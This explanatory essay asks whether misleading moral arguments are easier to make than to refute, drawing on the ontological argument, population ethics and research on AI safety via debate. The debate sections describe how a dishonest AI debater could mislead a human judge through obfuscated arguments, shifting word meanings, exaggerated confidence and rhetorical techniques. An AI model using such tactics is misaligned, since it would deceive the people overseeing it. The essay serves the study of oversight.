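# Why misleading moral arguments may be easier to produce than to refute

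## What the claim means and what would count against it

A misleading moral argument is one that makes a careful hearer more confident of a false or harmful moral conclusion, whatever the arguer's motives. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* describes fallacies in general in a similar way, as mistakes in reasoning that strike many people as cogent and that people may make sincerely or with intent to deceive.

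Writers since antiquity have suspected that misleading moral arguments take less work to make than to refute. A persuasive case for a bad conclusion may fill a page, while finding the mistake and showing it to others may take years. If the suspicion is right, people who settle moral questions by reasoning can go badly wrong in good faith, and anyone who produces persuasive text in bulk, by hand or with a language model, has an advantage over those who have to reply. If it is wrong, open argument will usually correct moral errors with a tolerable amount of work. Because the claim is about effort, someone can believe it and still think that the better argument wins in the end.

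### Detecting, locating and demonstrating a flaw

Bertrand Russell described this difficulty in the case of an argument outside ethics, the ontological argument for the existence of God. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he wrote that it is "easier to feel convinced that it must be fallacious" than to find out precisely where the fallacy lies. Anselm of Canterbury set out the argument in 1078. He defined God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that even an atheist who understands this definition has such a thing in mind. But a thing that exists in reality as well as in the mind is greater than one that exists only in the mind. If God existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

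Most readers of the ontological argument feel that something is wrong with it, but many cannot say what. *Russell and the Ontological Argument* (Landini, 2009) recounts how Russell's verdict changed. In 1894, as a student at Cambridge, he declared the argument sound. By 1905 he thought it was valid but assumed what it had to prove, since it needs the premise that there is exactly one most perfect being. In the *History* he judged it invalid. Landini works through Anselm's version in Russell's logical notation and puts most emphasis on a different fault. The reasoning shows at most that there could not be a single greatest being that fails to exist. It does not show that there is a greatest being, just as the impossibility of a married bachelor does not prove that there are any bachelors.

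Other critics objected to other steps. Immanuel Kant denied that existence is a property that could make a thing greater. Thomas Aquinas thought people do not know God's nature well enough to reason from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, the difficulty Russell noticed helps explain why such arguments have fascinated philosophers for almost a thousand years.

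This history involves three separate tasks: detecting a flaw (sensing that an argument is wrong), locating it (finding the faulty step), and demonstrating it (convincing a third party that the step is faulty). A person can succeed at one and fail at the next. Gaunilo of Marmoutiers, a contemporary of Anselm, detected a flaw without locating it when he observed that Anselm's reasoning would also prove that a perfect island exists. Anselm answered that the argument works only for a being that exists necessarily, and that an island could always be better than it is, so Gaunilo's objection did not settle the matter for a third party either. The philosopher Gareth Matthews remarks in *The Ontological Argument* that the argument's detractors outnumber its defenders today but are not obviously more acute or wiser.

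Detection is also the least trustworthy of these tasks. Russell felt certain in 1894 and later felt certain of the opposite. The problem is worse in ethics, because the feeling that an argument must be wrong somewhere can come from conscience or from habit and self-interest. A slaveholder reading an abolitionist pamphlet may have had the same feeling. Anyone who treats it as proof can dismiss every uncomfortable argument, and a misleading argument is dangerous partly because the person making it can accuse doubters of doing this.

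### Valid reasoning and false premises

A person can reject an argument and still believe its conclusion. Aquinas, for example, believed that God exists but rejected Anselm's argument that he does. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The crude moral argument "whatever is natural is right; revenge is natural; so revenge is right" is valid, but it is unsound if either premise is false, and a critic has to say which one is false and why.

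The argument can also fail if "natural" means "common among human beings" in the premise about revenge and "in keeping with our proper purpose" in the premise about what is right. Each premise then sounds plausible, but nothing connects them, so the argument is invalid. John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) discusses this kind of fallacy, drawing on Archbishop Richard Whately. Whately was concerned with related words, such as a noun and a verb from the same root, which people assume to correspond exactly in meaning. One of his examples is the argument that projectors are unfit to be trusted, this man has formed a project, and therefore he is unfit to be trusted. "Projector" then meant a promoter of wild schemes, but anybody may form a project. Whately noted that strict logical form would rule out even attempting such a fallacy. Ordinary prose allows it because good writers vary their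 words. To show the gap, the critic must restate the whole argument in stiff, repetitive language, which makes it longer and duller than the original.

### Checking a good answer and refuting a bad one

Arithmetic gives a clearer example of the effort needed to check an answer. Someone factoring 8,633 with pencil and paper can try the prime numbers in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Someone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. This difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one is called the generator–verifier gap. For factoring, the gap widens so quickly as numbers grow that widely used encryption systems depend on it.

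The multiplication is also a ground truth, meaning an independent check that all sides accept as settling whether an answer is right. Moral arguments have no such check. Evidence can settle their factual premises, but no procedure that all parties accept will settle whether a life of bare contentment is worth creating or whether a just end excuses a cruel means.

People who apply the generator–verifier gap to arguments often confuse how much harder it is to produce a good argument than to recognise it as good with how much harder it is to refute a bad argument than to produce it. Bad arguments can be hard to refute even if good ones are easy to recognise. Suppose a speaker falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. Making the claim takes a second, but a listener who wants to refute it by naming a factor has to try many divisions. A correct factorisation of the same number is easier to recognise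 than to find because it comes with its own evidence, whereas the listener refuting the false claim has to look for evidence.

Number theory has an exact counterpart of detecting a flaw without locating it. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if a number n greater than 2 is prime, then 2 multiplied by itself n − 1 times leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so the speaker's claim is false, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors. Anyone who finds them can quickly demonstrate the error to anybody else. Ethics lacks such a demonstration, because a philosopher who has located the bad premise in a moral argument usually faces an opponent who sincerely accepts it.

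### Why long arguments are hard to check

Length makes the refuter's work harder even when every step is plain. Let the doubt about a statement be the probability that it is false. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one is false can be no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Hence

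doubt about the conclusion ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

where d₁ to dₙ are the doubts about the premises. The American philosopher Ernest Adams made this rule a foundation of his work on the logic of probability. With three premises, each 95% certain, the conclusion is at least 85% certain. With twenty such premises the doubts add up to 100%, and the argument guarantees nothing about its conclusion.

That is the worst case. The actual probability that all twenty premises are true depends on how they are related. If they are independent, it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they tend to be true or false together, it can be as high as 95%. The conclusion may also be true for reasons outside the argument, so these figures measure how much support the argument gives its conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is overall.

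A hearer who takes the steps one at a time is likely to miss this. Each premise seems nearly certain, so the hearer grants it and then treats it as settled. After twenty premises, the conclusion seems to follow from things already agreed, even though the small doubts about each premise have added up to a large one.

A long argument can be hard to refute because the critic has to find a false premise, even though refuting one is enough. If exactly one of twenty premises is false and all look equally good, a critic who examines them in random order will have to examine ten or eleven on average to reach it, and will recognise it only if it looks worse under examination than it did at first. The author may not know where the fault is either. Researchers who study AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, call a long argument for a wrong answer "obfuscated"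 when some step in it is false and neither side can say which.

The rule on adding up doubt gives the hearer a modest defence, because it justifies not accepting a long argument even before anyone has found a mistake in it. But it counts equally against long arguments for true conclusions, so the hearer cannot use it to distinguish them from misleading ones.

### Where the suspicion comes from

The oldest version of the claim is the charge that the sophists, paid teachers of public speaking in fifth-century Athens, made the weaker argument the stronger. Aristophanes staged the accusation in *The Clouds*, and Plato's Socrates complains in the *Apology* that people had long made it against him. The charge covers only half of the modern claim. It implies that a skilled speaker can win with a bad argument, but leaves open whether an equally skilled opponent would have to work harder to refute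 it.

In *Economic Sophisms* (1845), Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist and campaigner for free trade, complained that his protectionist opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long and dry dissertations to show that it was only half true. His explanation was that a tariff visibly helps the factory it protects, while its harm is spread thinly over everyone who pays a little more. Defenders of the tariff can point at the factory, but critics have to trace effects that no single person notices. Bastiat was a party to the dispute, and losing advocates commonly feel that the other side has the easier job. Still, his explanation does not depend on his being right about tariffs. It applies wherever an argument cites a concentrated benefit and leaves out a scattered harm. If it is right, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse where the harm is the visible part.

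A more recent version comes from research on AI safety. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it, for instance by labeling a picture of one animal as another. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the long-term risks of AI, suggested that human values have a similar weakness and work well only within a limited range of situations. A researcher objected in the discussion that people can also reason slowly and explicitly, and so ought to notice when they meet such a case. Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are arguments that are "extremely persuasive but wrong". He granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said that both can err in the same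 direction, and that a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. He mentioned Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) asked for AI systems that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

The suggestion is a conjecture based on an analogy with image classifiers, and the analogy has weak points. The objector agreed with much of it but noted that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the one it evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. Another participant asked how someone's values could be mistaken if those values are themselves the standard. When a classifier mislabels an altered photograph of a panda, everyone can still see the panda, but there is no such simple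 way to tell that a persuasive moral argument has misled someone.

### The opposing view, and how to test it

Aristotle held the contrary opinion in the *Rhetoric*. He wrote that people have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true and usually arrive at it. True and just things tend by nature to prevail over their opposites, and the true and better case is nearly always easier to prove and to believe. When judges decide wrongly, he blamed the speakers who should have won. He expected truth to lose when its advocates were clumsy, and he thought it worth learning to argue both sides of a question, partly to be able to answer an opponent who argues unfairly. His view implies that equally skilled speakers persuade more successfully when they argue for a true claim than for a false one. Later experimenters can measure this difference as a truth advantage.

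A judge here is any person, court, audience or AI model that decides between arguments. Aristotle's view gains support if judges side with the truth when the advocates are well matched, and gains more if truth's advantage grows as the advocates improve. It loses support if a skilled advocate does as well with a false claim as with a true one, or if advocates who practice persuasion win over more judges without making their verdicts more accurate. Experiments can test this on questions whose answers the experimenters know, which are generally questions of fact. Applying the results to ethics requires assuming that people who can spot a bad argument about physics or history can also spot one about right and wrong.

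History also offers evidence, but how long a bad argument lasted does not show how hard it was to refute. An argument may last for two centuries even though its opponents refuted it within a year, because nobody with power cared to listen. Such a case counts against the claim, since the argument was easy to refute and money or force kept it alive. A case supports the claim if disinterested and capable people examined the argument, disliked its conclusion, and either could not say what was wrong with it or gave answers that later critics found mistaken.

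The claim also has to be tested against good arguments. If the case against slavery took as long to convince people as the case for it took to collapse, then moral opinion simply moves slowly, and bad arguments have no special advantage. Anyone can write a bad argument in a minute, but most bad arguments don't persuade careful listeners, so an estimate of the effort needed to produce a persuasive one has to include the failed attempts that nobody remembers.

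Ethics has no ground truth, so a historical test needs a substitute, and the most usable one is near-universal agreement after the fact. Almost nobody now defends chattel slavery, the killing of disabled people or revolutionary terror, so a reader can study the arguments for them without first settling who was right. Contested questions, such as abortion or eating animals, would not work because each side would call the other's arguments misleading. Agreement is a weaker standard than a mathematical check such as multiplication. Past societies agreed on things that their descendants find appalling, and a conclusion can lose support through war or legislation without anyone refuting the argument for it.

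Hindsight also distorts the sample, because modern readers know the verdict and tend to find the flaw more obvious than it was. Historians write little about arguments that were quickly refuted, and they cannot recognise as misleading the ones that still persuade everybody. Such cases can show how a misleading argument worked and what it took to expose it, but not what proportion of bad arguments are hard to refute. Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is a useful exception to the rule of choosing settled questions. Philosophers in that field have a short, valid argument for a conclusion that most of them find repugnant, and after decades of work they still disagree about which premise to give up.

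## Debates over physics puzzles: flaws that neither side could find

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave more true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems improve by playing against copies of themselves, as chess and Go programs do.

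The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on their claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This runs against the suspicion that misleading arguments may be easier to produce than to refute. Irving and colleagues added that only experiments could show whether their claim holds in a given setting, so experiments on debate bear directly on that suspicion.

### How a short debate could settle a long question

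Suppose two debaters disagree about where a traveller should go on vacation, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of objections that the two sides thought decisive, not a full list of considerations. If each side knows the best objection to the other's answer, a debater with a bad answer loses, and training rewards good answers.

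Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A debater who gives a different total must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If those two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent identifies a half with a wrong count, she splits that half again, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number, instead of testing a million.

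Irving and colleagues' general result is that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play is a strong assumption. In the prime-counting debate, it requires the opponent to always know which half is wrong.

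The first tests were simple enough for the assumption to hold. A program that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. It won 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to commit in advance. The researchers also played an informal game in which two people described a hidden photograph to a judge. One said it showed a cat and the other said it showed a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. Lying was extremely difficult because every false detail had to fit the details around it and the honest player could see the photograph. Irving and colleagues warned that success at this game would be weak evidence about complex moral questions, where a judge may start with a mistaken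 moral feeling that no argument will change.

### The physics debates

A team at OpenAI then tried questions that require reasoning. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, dates the start of this work to the second half of 2019. People played the part of the AI systems, with one debater arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters knew a good deal of physics, and the team recruited judges online who knew little, so that the gap between them resembled the gap between a capable AI system and its human supervisor. The questions were simple but counterintuitive puzzles. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), states that most of them came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asked what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt.

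Paid judges were often inattentive, so the team accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong (Barnes and Christiano, 2020, *Debate update*). The second condition kept the puzzles hard for the judges.

Beth Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that in free-form debates, a dishonest debater could evade criticism of a hidden flaw, pretend that the critic had meant something else, or insist that the other side had made the real mistake. A judge who heard two physicists accuse each other of error could not tell which accusation to pursue. The team therefore made debaters state separate claims. The debaters then focused on one disputed claim, split it into smaller claims, and continued until the judge could decide. A debater who chose which claim to examine lost a small part of the score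 and regained it only by exposing a real mistake, which discouraged choosing at random.

Even under these rules, debaters could mislead judges with ambiguous words. In the iceberg puzzle, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice with the air bubble inside it in another. A judge who looked at one part at a time did not notice the switch. The remedy was cross-examination, which meant saving a copy of the debater at each statement and later asking that copy what the statement meant. Because the copy has not seen the later argument, it can't pick the meaning that would help there, and it must commit to one meaning or risk a contradiction. People can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had read only the debate up to that point answered instead.

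Debaters could win by exaggerating their confidence, so Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turned out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The new rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the exaggerator loses on average.

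These changes dealt with debaters who would not commit themselves, but they did not help when a dishonest debater committed to every step of an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that such a debater could often present an obfuscated argument, in which each step was plainly stated and both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could find the false step. The honest debater could truthfully say only that each step had a small chance of being false.

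The evidence that this tactic works is weaker than its influence on later research might suggest. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated it by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at the tactic with practice. She did not think others had to find this convincing. In the physics debates, people who wanted debate to succeed and had fixed several of its other flaws could not fix this one, but that does not establish how often the tactic would deceive a judge.

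### A false claim about a 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X, then claims separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The opponent can use a quick test, related to Fermat's, to show that RSA-2048 is not prime. This means at least one of the claims must be false, but the test doesn't show which.

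For 8,633, the number factored earlier, the two claims could be that no prime up to 46 divides it and that no prime from 47 to 92 does. These ranges are enough because a number that is not prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A listener can check both claims in a few minutes. The square root of RSA-2048 has 309 digits, and no known method could search the primes up to it in practice.

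Splitting the claims further does not help the honest side. If the honest debater could always pick the half that contains the smaller factor, about 1,024 choices would identify that factor, so winning this way would amount to factoring RSA-2048. A debater who has to guess, with even odds each time, has a one in 1,024 chance of still being on the branch with the false claim after ten choices. The debate almost always ends at a true claim, and the honest debater seems to have had nothing to object to.

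The procedure is nearly the same as in the prime-counting debate, where it favoured the truth, but here the opponent knows less. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could tell which half was wrong, so lies were easy to refute. When debaters have ordinary ability, one of them can divide an easy question (is this number prime?) into hard ones (does it have a factor in this range?), and refuting the lie then takes vastly more work than telling it.

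### Why an honest long argument can look the same

A judge could check steps at random instead of relying on the debaters. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it, and needs to check 500 for an even chance. The judge also learns little from finding nothing. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument has no false step and that it has exactly one. After 20 checks that find nothing, the probability of a false step has fallen only from 50% to 49.5%. After 500, it is still 33%.

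If the judge rejected every long argument whose opponent claims to know that it is flawed, a dishonest debater could defeat sound arguments by making the same claim. For example, to show that RSA-2048 is not prime, the honest debater has to prove that the primality test is reliable, first by proving a lemma and then by proving that the test is always right if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater can answer that some step in this proof must be wrong, though it is impossible to say which. Each debater is then accusing the other of an error that neither can locate. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

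Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test would be fairly easy to find, but a factor of RSA-2048 would not. Failure to find a fault would then be evidence for the proof but would not be evidence about the factors. The physics puzzles had no such contrast. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments in steps that a layperson could follow, they reached about thirty claims with less than half of the argument finished. An error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

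Part of the difficulty is that experts seldom believe things for the reasons they would give a beginner. A physicist may know the answer to a puzzle because a certain approach has always worked on similar problems, but a judge cannot check that experience step by step. The same experience may make the physicist suspicious of an opponent's argument. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because reasoning about energy is usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would not know what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge who is that unfamiliar with a subject cannot tell whether an expert's suspicion is well founded or pretended. In the terms used earlier, the expert has detected the flaw but cannot locate or demonstrate it.

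Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely on a long argument if it is small enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many mistakes. Robustness makes a failed argument much easier to detect. For example, if an argument of 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 are false, a judge who checks 20 steps of a failed argument will find a false one about 88% of the time.

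### Prover–estimator debate

Theorists have since looked for debate rules that protect the honest side. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which is impractical when the argument is enormous.

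In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), three of the same researchers proposed a protocol that changes the opponent's job. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, but does not have to say which of them is false. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, which the prover divides in turn. In every round the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In the last round a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

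Suppose, for example, that a round has ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one blindly and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. The tenth time it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so on average the prover gains nothing. To do better, the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, so the estimator does not need to find the false claim.

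The theorem shows that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to what it earns from answers that happen to be correct, without needing much more computation than the prover. It also shows that an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average reward against any estimator, provided that it can answer every smaller claim that might come up and that its argument is stable.

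Stability makes precise the robustness that Barnes and Christiano had asked for. Let ε be the largest probability of error in any of the smaller claims. An argument is stable to degree ρ if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. This makes ρ 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance. For an argument that needs every one of its premises, ρ equals the number of premises, as in the earlier rule on adding up doubt. With twenty such premises, ρ is 20, and the argument is five times less stable than the one from the drug studies.

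The guarantee for the estimator has practical limits. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody has. It therefore shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find it. The bound on its size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few claims. The guarantees also concern average rewards over many debates, so a judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular one.

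The history of the proof illustrates how hard mistakes are to see. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. According to the July 2026 revision, three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error. All sides in mathematics accept the same standard of proof, and the others agreed to change the faulty definition once somebody had found it.

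The main objection to the protocol is that it does not remove the problem Barnes and Christiano wanted to solve, which was how to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot do this when an argument is unstable, and that a prover that relies on an unstable argument loses on average whether or not the argument is honest. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so the researchers suggest having a computer check them. It is not yet known how many other important truths have stable arguments behind them. Where a stable argument exists, though, refuting a misleading argument takes about as much computation as making it, which supports the opposing view.

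### When the judge is the weak point

Experiments after 2020 mostly concerned questions on which a debater could produce decisive evidence. In the earliest, debaters had one or two turns to persuade a judge about reading-comprehension questions, and according to Michael and colleagues the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their own experiment allowed longer exchanges, with quotations from the text and questions from the judge, and found that debate can help a judge who lacks the debaters' information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their results also suggest that judges reach the truth more often when debaters are more persuasive, as Aristotle would have predicted. But a debater who can quote the passage that settles the question has already located the opponent's mistake. Michael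 and colleagues left future work on harder questions to test whether obfuscated arguments interfere with debate.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether judges recognise the truth when one side argues more artfully. Language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, neither side had a special advantage. In the others, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical techniques. They strengthened the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the other half. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, without the story itself, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

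The techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The study therefore supports a general effect but does not show which technique produced it. The techniques helped true and false accusations alike. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side with the rhetorical advantage. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

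The study's design limits what it can show about debate. Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the favoured side and none moved away, so the human judges saw debates selected for their likely effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out what the other side was doing. Debate is supposed to work through such replies, but the study measures how far presentation sways a judge when nobody comments on it.

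Even leaving technique aside, the judges' accuracy is a problem for the opposing view. They were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. The speaking order was fixed for each story, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the four stories. Overall, roughly half of the verdicts were correct, which is no better than chance. The researchers had made the task difficult by having the other side accuse the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed. Still, truth had little advantage, although both sides worked from the same evidence and the models had instructions not to invent facts.

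### What changes in ethics

All of these methods narrow a disagreement to something a judge can check, such as a pixel, the date a passport will arrive or whether a number is prime. But a moral disagreement may come down to a question that no one can check. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a woman should keep a private promise to a dying friend to spend his money on his racehorses, when a hospital could save lives with it. They can settle how much money there is, what she promised and how many lives the hospital would save. They may still disagree about whether a promise binds her when the only person who could complain if she broke it is dead. That question is short and the judge understands every word of it, but the judge's answer is an opinion of the same kind as the debaters', and another judge may give the opposite one.

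The theory of debate treats human judgement as the standard in the last round. It assumes that the judge can get simple facts right in a debate about physics, and that the judge's moral views are correct, at least about the simplest cases, in a debate about ethics. If those views are wrong, even a perfectly run debate will lead to a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as a remedy for prejudice. A vote corrects errors that differ from one judge to another, but it leaves in place, or even strengthens, an error that most people in a society share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol does not address.

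The physics experimenters also had a book with the answers, so they knew which debater was honest even when that debater could not find the false step. This is how Barnes and Christiano could recognise the problem. Researchers who now set AI models to debate moral dilemmas have no such book, and in a moral debate between people, each side may sincerely believe that it is the honest one.

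## The mere addition argument: a valid argument with no agreed flaw

In the physics debates, a false step could go unnoticed among dozens of true ones. The mere addition argument, a disputed argument in population ethics from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has so few steps that a reader can keep them all in mind.

The argument compares possible populations and asks which would be better, other things being equal. Let a number stand for how well a life goes. A life above zero is worth living, a life below zero is worse than no life at all, and a life at 100 is excellent. Parfit drew his populations as blocks, but numbers make the steps easier to check:

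| World | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 40 | 1,400 billion | 70 |
| B | 20 billion at 75 | 1,500 billion | 75 |

A+ is A with ten billion extra people. Their lives are less good than those of the first ten billion but well worth living, and their existence does not make the others worse off. Parfit called this change mere addition, and it does not seem to make the world worse. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing and perfect equality, so it seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. This inference relies on transitivity, the rule that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

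Many people could accept that B is better than A, but the same steps apply to B. We add 20 billion people at level 30, then bring everyone to a little over 56. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a quarter. After sixteen rounds there are about 655 trillion people at level 1, and by the same reasoning their world, usually called Z, is better than A. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He suggested that the only good things in such lives might be muzak and potatoes.

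Parfit himself claimed only that A+ is not worse than A, which rules out A being better than B but does not carry the argument down to Z. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) avoids this problem with a version in which the original people gain. The first world has a million people at welfare level 100. In the second, the same million are at 101 and 99 million others are at 1. In the third, all 100 million are at 3. Everyone who would exist in the second world has reason to be glad of it, and the third has more total welfare than the second, shared equally. These two comparisons lead from a small, flourishing population to a large one with lives barely worth living.

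### Rejecting the addition or the equalising

Critics most often reject the addition premise. Someone who judges a population by its average welfare can say that A+ is worse than A because the average falls from 100 to 70. But adding a billion people in torment, at −100, to A instead would lower the average only to about 82. The average view therefore implies that adding the tormented people is better than adding ten billion people with lives worth living. Philosophers call this implication the Sadistic Conclusion.

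Another way to reject the premise is to set a critical level above zero and say that only lives above it make the world better. If the level is 50, a life at 1 counts as −49 and a life at −100 counts as −150. A world of 31 billion people whose lives are just worth living is then worse than a world of ten billion people in torment. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson accept a result of this kind. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) wrote that he could not see how such a view could be true.

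Each extra life might instead add less value as the population grows, so that the value of all the extra lives together could never exceed some limit. Parfit objected that suffering does not work this way, since the millionth person in agony matters as much as the first. On some versions of this view, the value of having a child today would also depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) constructs a ranking that escapes both conclusions, but calls the escape superficial. It also argues that a related conclusion, about additions to an existing population, need not seem repugnant.

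Parfit preferred to deny that B is better than A+. He thought the loss of the best things in life could make a world worse even if total welfare rose and everyone became equal. This is most plausible when the fall is steep. In one of his examples, the best lives drop from level 200 to level 2, where there is no art, science or deep friendship. But Huemer objects that the view could make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medical care. Parfit admitted that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and other composers only slightly inferior to Haydn, so it is hard to say where the irreplaceable loss occurs.

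### Chains of small steps

Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, gave up transitivity instead. He suggested in 1987 that B could be better than A+, and A+ no worse than A, while A was better than B. He and Stuart Rachels later supported this with examples that do not involve creating anyone. A slightly milder pain that lasted two years would seem worse than a year of extreme torture. A still milder pain that lasted twice as long again would seem worse than that, and so on down to a mild ache. Yet most people would say that a mild ache, however long it lasted, could not be worse than the year of torture.

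If "worse than" is transitive, one of these judgements is mistaken. If a year of pain starts at intensity 100 and loses one point at each step, 99 steps lead to an ache of intensity 1. If the duration also doubles at each step, that ache lasts about 6 × 10²⁹ years. Temkin and Rachels kept all the judgements and concluded that "worse than" is not transitive. Huemer distrusts the last judgement because nobody can imagine such a long period. He notes that in the version about pleasure, fifty years of ecstasy may seem better than any amount of mild pleasure, but a single second of ecstasy does not seem better than a thousand years of mild pleasure.

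Giving up transitivity also makes it hard to choose. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and can go on paying forever. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, points out a related problem. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, and each outcome is worse than some other, then every available act is wrong. A defender can answer that such choices are genuine dilemmas, or that morality doesn't apply to them. But Arrhenius argues that a similar contradiction arises when the premises are about which acts are right and wrong, so abandoning transitivity does not remove the problem.

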